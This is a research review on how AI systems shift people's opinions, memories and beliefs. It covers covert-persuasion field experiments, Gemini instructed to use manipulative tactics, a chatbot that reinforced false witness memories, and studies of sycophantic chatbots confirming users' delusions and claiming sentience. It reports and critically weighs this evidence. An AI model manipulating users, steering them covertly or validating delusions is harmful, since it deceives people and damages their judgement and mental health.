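Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without help. Their attitudes moved less, so the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect. People may come to believe what they have written, either to be consistent or because they infer their opinions from their own words. However, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words. Self-selection probably did not cause this, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none should tend to start further from its position. Reading the suggestions while composing an argument may be enough to shift attitudes. The list may also have had less effect because people read it before the writing task,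 so its arguments were less fresh in their minds by the time of the survey.

The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier positions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the 2023 study, which did not measure opinions before the writing task.

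Telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before they wrote or immediately afterwards. Yet Orchinik and Rand's short warning roughly halved the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot. One possible reason is that people can discount arguments they recognise as the chatbot's, but may regard an essay they wrote with an assistant as their own thinking. The study of writing assistants may also have been too small to detect a similar reduction. Its design needed at least four groups, so equal groups would have had at most about 275 people each. A warning that halved an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would probably go undetected in groups that small.

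Connected teams have repeated the finding that a slanted writing assistant changes its users' attitudes. A search of preprints found no direct replication by an independent team and no contrary result. Both studies measured attitudes soon after participants wrote, so whether the change lasts is unknown.

### An independent test with job applicants

The closest independent evidence comes from *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026). In the study, 672 people used an AI autocomplete tool while evaluating the résumés of "Jennifer" and "John", two applicants for a financial analyst job. The tool's suggestions for Jennifer stressed competence (which stereotypes associate with men), warmth (which they associate with women) or neutral traits. Its suggestions for John were always neutral.

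The suggestions clearly changed what people wrote. They used more words about competence when the tool suggested such words, and more about warmth when it suggested those. Their impressions of Jennifer changed less consistently. People given competence suggestions rated her as less warm and less friendly than people given neutral suggestions did, but not as significantly more skilled. The share who would hire her was 44.6% with competence suggestions, 41.5% with neutral ones and 39.7% with warmth suggestions. These differences could easily be due to chance.

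Liu and colleagues also conclude that the competence suggestions closed a pay gap. On average, participants offered Jennifer $984 less than John with neutral suggestions and $356 less with competence suggestions, and only the first gap was statistically significant. But this does not show that the two gaps differ from each other. The gap was also smaller with warmth suggestions ($671) than with neutral ones, which is hard to explain if stereotyped language lowers pay.

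Participants could see their own written evaluations while they rated the applicants' traits, so the ratings may partly reflect that text. The experiment is therefore better evidence of an effect on writing than of an effect on judgement. The effect of biased suggestions on what people write has been independently replicated, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites further work in which the opinions or framing of suggestions carried over into the text.

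### What ordinary assistants do to opinions on the page

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without giving them a side to argue. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's agreement rating, bullet points or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the AI versions, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

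Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been produced rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme when AI had helped, and rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were smaller, but remained, when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme. Yet in a follow-up with 669 writers, telling them that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

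Ordinary assistants can evidently distort how an opinion comes across. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the AI made people's own positions look more extreme to readers instead of pulling everyone towards one side, but the researchers did not measure whether the writers' attitudes changed. The experiments that found a change in attitudes all used assistants with a much stronger slant than an ordinary product is likely to have.

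### Errors that people keep

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people performed a mock medical classification task with or without help from an AI that made a systematic error. People who had the AI's help copied its error and kept making it when they later did the task without the AI.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also examined where an AI's bias might come from. Participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and said whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, so any other proportion of "more sad" answers is a bias. The table shows the bias at each step as it passes from people to an AI and back to other people.

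| Step | Who judged the faces | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 people working alone | 53.1% |
| 2 | An image-recognition network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| 3 | 50 new people, before seeing the network's answers | 49.9% |
| 4 | The same new people, in the first of six blocks with the network | 50.7% |
| 5 | The same new people, in the last block | 61.4% |

In steps 4 and 5, people gave their own answer, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. The percentages in the table count only people's first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group of faces, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just deferring to it.

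The network made the bias larger because the human answers it was trained on were noisy, with only 63% correct. When an answer is hard to predict from the picture, guessing the more common one is a good strategy. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy for such labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a similar 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

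In a similar chain made up only of people, another 50 participants saw human answers instead of the network's, and their own judgements did not become significantly more biased. The human answers were less biased than the network's to begin with, at 54.8% "more sad", which explains part of the difference. The effect also depended on where people thought the answers came from. Those who thought the network's answers came from a person still became more biased, but only reached 55.3% "more sad".

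The experiment ran the loop only once. Nobody trained a new network on the answers from step 5, so the results do not show that the bias keeps growing with each round. The people in step 3 had also started with a slight bias towards "sad", which disappeared with practice before the network brought it back.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the answer by about 25 percentage points, and after five blocks of trials with it, people's own estimates had risen by 5 points. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates by a similar amount, and people noticed its influence more than the biased algorithm's.

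Those networks and algorithms were built for the experiments, but Stable Diffusion is a widely used image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. They then asked people to pick which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% of the time afterwards. The share did not rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns. The experiment had only 100 participants, but a follow-up in the same paper found the effect again. This is the clearest case here of an unmodified product shifting people's judgements, but participants answered soon after seeing the images, and the researchers do not know how long the effect lasts.

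The general claim that people absorb a consistent bias from an AI into their own judgements has been independently replicated. Vicente and Matute, and separately Glickman and Sharot, found this effect using different tasks. The evidence for the full sequence, in which bias passes from people to an AI and back to people, comes from one paper.

### Partisan chatbots and false memories

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with a chatbot while forming opinions on unfamiliar political topics and dividing a budget among public services. The chatbot had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In both tasks, people moved towards a slanted chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the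 correlation was weak. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be partisan, so we can't infer much from the size of the effect about ordinary models, whose political leanings are milder.

An adviser's mistakes can also alter what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered misleading questions from a language-model chatbot, which confirmed their wrong answers and elaborated on them. Others answered the same questions in a survey or from a scripted chatbot, and a control group had no interview. People interviewed by the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. Their number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

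The comparison with the survey is more informative than the one with the control group, because misleading questions can distort memory without any AI. Unlike the survey, the chatbot agreed with wrong answers, as it had been instructed to do, so the experiment resembles a badly designed police interview more than an ordinary conversation with an assistant. Both this result and the budget result rest on one team's evidence, so each should count as a single study for now.

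### Does manipulation work better than ordinary argument?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Gemini's developer Google DeepMind, examines how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether those tactics change people's minds. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

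In each study, one group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote a particular option and use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive. A third group read one-sided flip cards. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group.

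The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. In simulated conversations where it only had to help someone reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. These rates are approximate because the language model that flagged the tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of the hard ones.

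Using the tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the policy results. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the promoted option.

| Subject | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
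| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and investments, both versions of the AI clearly outperformed the flip cards, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The manipulative version changed significantly more people's minds than the other only for health. Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics in the health conversations, so they cannot say whether the tactics caused this difference. In the policy conversations, beliefs changed less when the AI appealed to fear and guilt and more when it blamed an out-group, but these are only correlations.

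Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 52% of people who read the flip cards on investments staked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that talked to the AI. The AI made people more willing to sign a petition on a policy, but not significantly more willing to donate. It had no significant effect on either behaviour in the health studies.

The differences between subjects do not necessarily mean that people are harder to influence about health. The health flip cards presented their points as reviews by other users and were more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects, so the AI was compared with a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health, perhaps because of its safeguards.

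Responses also differed by country, but the evidence that the AI's effect differed is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for example, they were more willing to sign up or pay for something, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. But these comparisons pooled the AI groups with the flip-card groups, so they don't show whether the AI's effect varied by country. Testing that would require comparing the AI with the flip cards separately in each country.

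All nine studies come from one paper, and both AI groups talked to a model with a hidden aim. The results therefore apply to chatbots set up to steer their users, and don't measure how far an assistant without such an aim would shift users' judgements.

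## Do the effects found in experiments appear in ordinary use?

Most experiments on AI and political attitudes have paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. In ordinary use, people choose the subject themselves, and most of their conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with politics. The effect on a whole population therefore depends on how many people AI reaches as well as how much it changes their minds:

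average effect on the population = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Survey experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on the people who have it, but not how many people would have one in everyday life. If such a conversation raises support for a ballot measure by 20 percentage points, and 1% of voters have one, support among all voters rises by only 0.2 points. If half of the conversations argued for the measure and half against it, their effects on the vote would largely cancel out.

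### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides the best evidence on both parts of the formula. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot, which let them change its hidden instructions. It had web search, voice conversation and other features of commercial products, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

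The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to the chatbot. They could also import their preferences from an AI they already used. Their average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

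In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when the subject came up naturally | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly persuasive |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

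The study tested persuasion only on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. In the stealth group, the chatbot could make its case at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, when someone was already discussing a subject such as jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected persuasion to be easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI developers also have more reason to promote UBI than to take sides on abortion, because it is a possible response to jobs lost to AI.

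Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The result was significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but seven weekly surveys during that period had detected no effect. A single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

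The researchers also treated answers to a question about a $1,500 monthly UBI as if they were votes. The overt conversation added 21 percentage points to the side the chatbot argued for. Stealth persuasion added 1 point, with an interval from -1.6 to 3.7 points.

The overt result replicates the basic finding that a chatbot instructed to persuade changes political attitudes immediately. The replication is independent of the large studies by Hackenburg and Lin, because none of the three authors worked on them, but Kalla did work on Chen's study of seven models. The result is especially useful because the participants came from voter records, whereas Hackenburg, Chen and Walter all recruited through Prolific.

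Users of the survey platform Prolific may be easier to persuade than other people. In a pilot with 1,000 of them, one conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models used in the field experiment. Both effects were larger than the 0.36 among voters, but the researchers did not test why, and the conversations or the spread of opinion may also have differed.

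### Why the stealth effect was so small

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see UBI mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, but the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

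The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to stealth persuasion with everyone who was not, including people whose chatbot never mentioned UBI, which preserves the random assignment. It is also the more useful figure for judging what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions.

Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its assigned side. This is lower than 60% because some mentions did not clearly take that side. If the instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

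Low exposure explains only part of the gap between stealth and overt persuasion. The stealth argument reached 51% of people. If it had persuaded them as much as an overt conversation, the group's average would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

The message was much shorter in the stealth conversations, where the chatbot used a median of 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Timing probably mattered as well, because people answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation but possibly weeks after the last stealth mention. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

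Mentioning UBI more often did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict which people would give the chatbot the most chances to raise UBI. The top third of the stealth group went on to have 2.4 times as many conversations containing persuasion as the bottom third, but their attitudes did not change by a larger amount.

A hidden slant can have a larger effect when people actually discuss the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot. For some, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for others it was told to be balanced. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after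 nine weeks. The researchers had not preregistered this test, but it suggests that secrecy is not the main reason stealth persuasion about UBI was weak.

The stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues argue that a company pushing harder would risk losing customers. That is plausible, but the stealth group did not use the chatbot significantly less, and because participants were earning money by using it, the experiment was a poor test of whether customers would leave.

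### Limits of the field experiment

The experiment made persuasion easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, the researchers steered them towards economics, and UBI is less divisive than most subjects in American politics. But the experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The instructions were restrained, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and had been told that they might see persuasive material.

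Fewer than one in a thousand people invited to the study enrolled, and the final participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

Velez and colleagues list six departures from their registered plan. The most important was cancelling a second survey, due four weeks after the first, because the stealth effect was so small. That survey would have shown whether the effects lasted. The tenfold difference therefore applies only to attitudes at the end of the experiment, and it could shrink if the effect of the overt conversation faded quickly.

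The researchers also departed from their plan by adding the economics features midway. All the groups received these features, so they do not bias the comparison, but they did raise exposure. The researchers compared the weekly results with a larger control group than planned, changed how they predicted openings for UBI, and ran a required check on those predictions after seeing preliminary results. Finally, they chose a method for converting answers into votes, which the plan had not specified, and applied a stricter statistical correction to people's ratings of the chatbot.

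The finding that stealth persuasion has little effect in everyday use comes from a single study, which was barely large enough to detect an effect of 0.034.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) give figures on US conversations with Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* covers the spring using other Anthropic data.

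| Type of conversation | Period in 2026 | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and public records | April–May | About 0.5% |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | One week in September | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | The same week | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | The same week | 0.01% |
| Politics, broadly defined | Election Day | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

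The definition makes a large difference, but conversations about elections clearly became much more common as the vote approached. Free Systems found a smaller rise in eight states that held primaries in May, where the political share of conversations grew by about 20% relative to 22 states with later primaries.

Most people were looking for information. Only 3% of the political conversations in the spring ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding about judicial races and ballot measures than about prominent contests. People may be easier to influence on these less prominent votes, since Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on a little-known Massachusetts ballot measure than on the presidential race.

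These figures may not apply to other chatbots. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that only about 3% to 4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week.

A large share of people can also discuss politics with chatbots even when political conversations are a small share of the total. Someone who asks about the election once in 200 conversations has been exposed, although only 0.5% of their conversations were political. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults conducted just after the July 2024 general election. It estimates that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot before the election to look up political information relevant to their choice. When asked about their sources of political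 information over the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots and 54% named television, the most common source.

### What happens when people ask for information

Looking something up is different from talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade. In a randomised trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects.

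Researching the statements increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with AI as with search. But the interval around the estimated difference was wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. People finished in about 18 minutes with AI and 20 with search.

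Doing research also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount in both groups. So an ordinary chatbot can change someone's political views without changing them more than the search they would otherwise have done. In the population formula, the effect on exposed people should therefore be measured against what they would have done without AI.

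In further trials with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic. On average, the instructions made no difference to what people believed. This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. It may have moved people towards the truth on some subjects and away from it on others, so that the effects cancelled out. The result is therefore better evidence about political knowledge than about persuasion.

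The finding that chatbots improve political knowledge about as much as internet search comes from one study. It covered short sessions in one country and did not include the newest chatbots, which can search the web, or any model known for a strong political bias. Many search engines have also since added AI summaries to their results.

### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign has to spend money to find voters who will talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared this cost with that of ordinary campaigning. They first ran two experiments on 10,417 people and found that Claude chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration policy remained after five weeks. This is further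 evidence, from a team other than Hackenburg's or Lin's, that part of the effect lasts about a month.

The researchers then divided the cost of reaching one person by the probability of persuading them.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
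| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advert only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the experimental effects. They assumed that the chatbot's full effect would occur in real life, but that only 1% of the advert's would, which was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of the advert down to about $7 per persuaded voter. The advert becomes the cheapest option once its real effect is more than about 2% of the experimental one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too generous to the chatbot.

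They also conclude that adverts are much easier to scale up. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 extra votes. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the advert offering a reward, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of those who saw it. The estimate for YouTube is 0.05%. The two percentages are similar because the chatbot persuades far more of the people it talks to, but hardly anyone starts a conversation.

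### Is the danger overstated?

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have the long, detailed political discussions that are most persuasive in experiments. The field experiment supports this caution, since the chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade people and had little effect when it did.

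Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies has not translated to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, Tadepalli reasons, we should be able to see the effects. But a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point would be very hard to see among all the other influences on an election. Luettgau and colleagues also describe field data linking chatbot use to attitudes and behaviour as extremely sparse, so the lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none.

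People who are more worried can point to growing exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in Import AI (2026), argue that as access spreads, the question is how, where and for whom people will use AI's persuasive ability. Campaigns can also bring up politics before voters do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

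Campaigns are also learning how they might influence the answers of chatbots they do not own, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have more control over what chatbots say about them than they realise. Those answers could reach people as they are deciding how to vote.

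Small effects can matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues accept. If 0.2% of voters switch sides, the margin changes by 0.4 points. They estimated that stealth persuasion changed votes by 1 point, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the real effect is zero or large enough to decide a close race. A company trying to sway an election this way would also have to push most users in the same direction, and outside auditors could look for the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly.

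The evidence so far favours a cautious view of how much a general-purpose assistant can persuade people covertly. The field experiment did not test AI text messages or attempts to shape the sources chatbots use, so its small effect is a poor guide to what those methods could achieve.

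## What do chat logs and clinical reports show about chatbots and delusional beliefs?

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who became convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that it was conscious, that they had made a historic discovery, or that someone was watching them. The press often calls this "AI psychosis". A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

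The claim is that long conversations with a chatbot can start, strengthen or sustain delusions in some users. To show that a chatbot started a delusion, researchers need to know that the person was not already ill, but a chatbot could strengthen the delusions of someone who has been ill for years. The randomised experiments on agreeable chatbots measured ordinary opinions, and the simulations of belief spirals involved no people, so the evidence on delusions must come from case reports, chat logs and patient records.

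### From a hypothesis to a patient

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, many users and relatives have since contacted him about such experiences. In a later editorial, he called for more research, starting with case reports from clinics.

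*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed reports, describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

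She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said "You're not crazy." Several hours later, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital in an agitated state. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics and sleep medication. Her delusions went away, and she left after seven days.

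Three months later, the delusion about her brother returned. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she was using ChatGPT heavily again, and she had slept little while travelling. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it did little to encourage the delusion this time.

The psychiatrists read her chat logs and observed her symptoms and recovery. They inferred that the chatbot had helped to form her first delusions. The logs show that it encouraged the idea as she became convinced of it, but not whether she would have become psychotic without it, because sleep loss and stimulants are also risk factors. The relapse doesn't resolve this, since several of those risk factors returned at the same time. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode is consistent with a more coincidental role for the chatbot.

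Other case reports are also hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, whose title attributes the psychosis itself to drugs, describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast his symptoms as a spiritual awakening.

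### Nineteen users who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of transcripts, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

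The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional belief or a claim that the chatbot is conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. Some codes were much less reliable. When two researchers checked all 133 messages that Gemini flagged as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82.

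Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of theirs, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

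These percentages describe what happened in the logs, but not how unusual it was. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why the 19 became deluded.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. It rated the potential as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

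About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) was rated as having severe potential for distortion. In some of these, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. In conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude more often validated what users already believed than invented something false. The potential for distortion grew during most of these conversations.

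The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it or telling Claude "you've opened my eyes". They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of the belief, and most expressed no regret.

Neither figure is a rate of delusions, because the severe category includes made-up information of any kind. Conversations were also rated without knowledge of what the user had believed before, so a long-standing delusion could look the same as a new one. The ratings are imprecise too. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would count toward that 95%.

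### Low rates and large numbers

Even a very low rate can mean many cases. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rate as Claude and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting reality. The number of people would be smaller, because one person can have several such conversations.

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week.

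OpenAI warns that detection errors could greatly inflate such a figure. Suppose that 0.02% of users have these symptoms, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would report 0.07%, more than three times the true rate. Missed cases would lower the figure. The figure also doesn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT, since people who already have psychosis use it too.

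### What psychiatrists have recorded

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the September 2022 to June 2025 health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 with worsened delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as learning about their symptoms.

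Those 11 are probably an undercount, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, but Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among staff.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a similar search by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. It was the first psychotic episode for 61% of the 28. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had used it, which shows that AI can feature in a delusion without a chatbot's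 encouragement.

The Vanderbilt team also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and was mainly the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely appeared to have triggered new symptoms. The team based these judgements on clinical notes, using a rating system that has not been clinically validated. Still, the judgements support the claim that chatbots strengthen delusions more than the claim that chatbots start them.

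Bergson and colleagues link the cases to GPT-4o's sycophancy because 24 of the 28 came after the model's release in May 2024. This is weak evidence, since more than half of the study period fell after the release, and about 16 cases would be expected then even if nothing had changed. Chatbot use also grew, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that news reports led him to expect a wave of patients with "AI psychosis", but it never came. This is compatible with the Vanderbilt result, because if a large medical centre identified 28 cases in more than three years, many individual psychiatrists would see none.

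### Why counting cases is not enough

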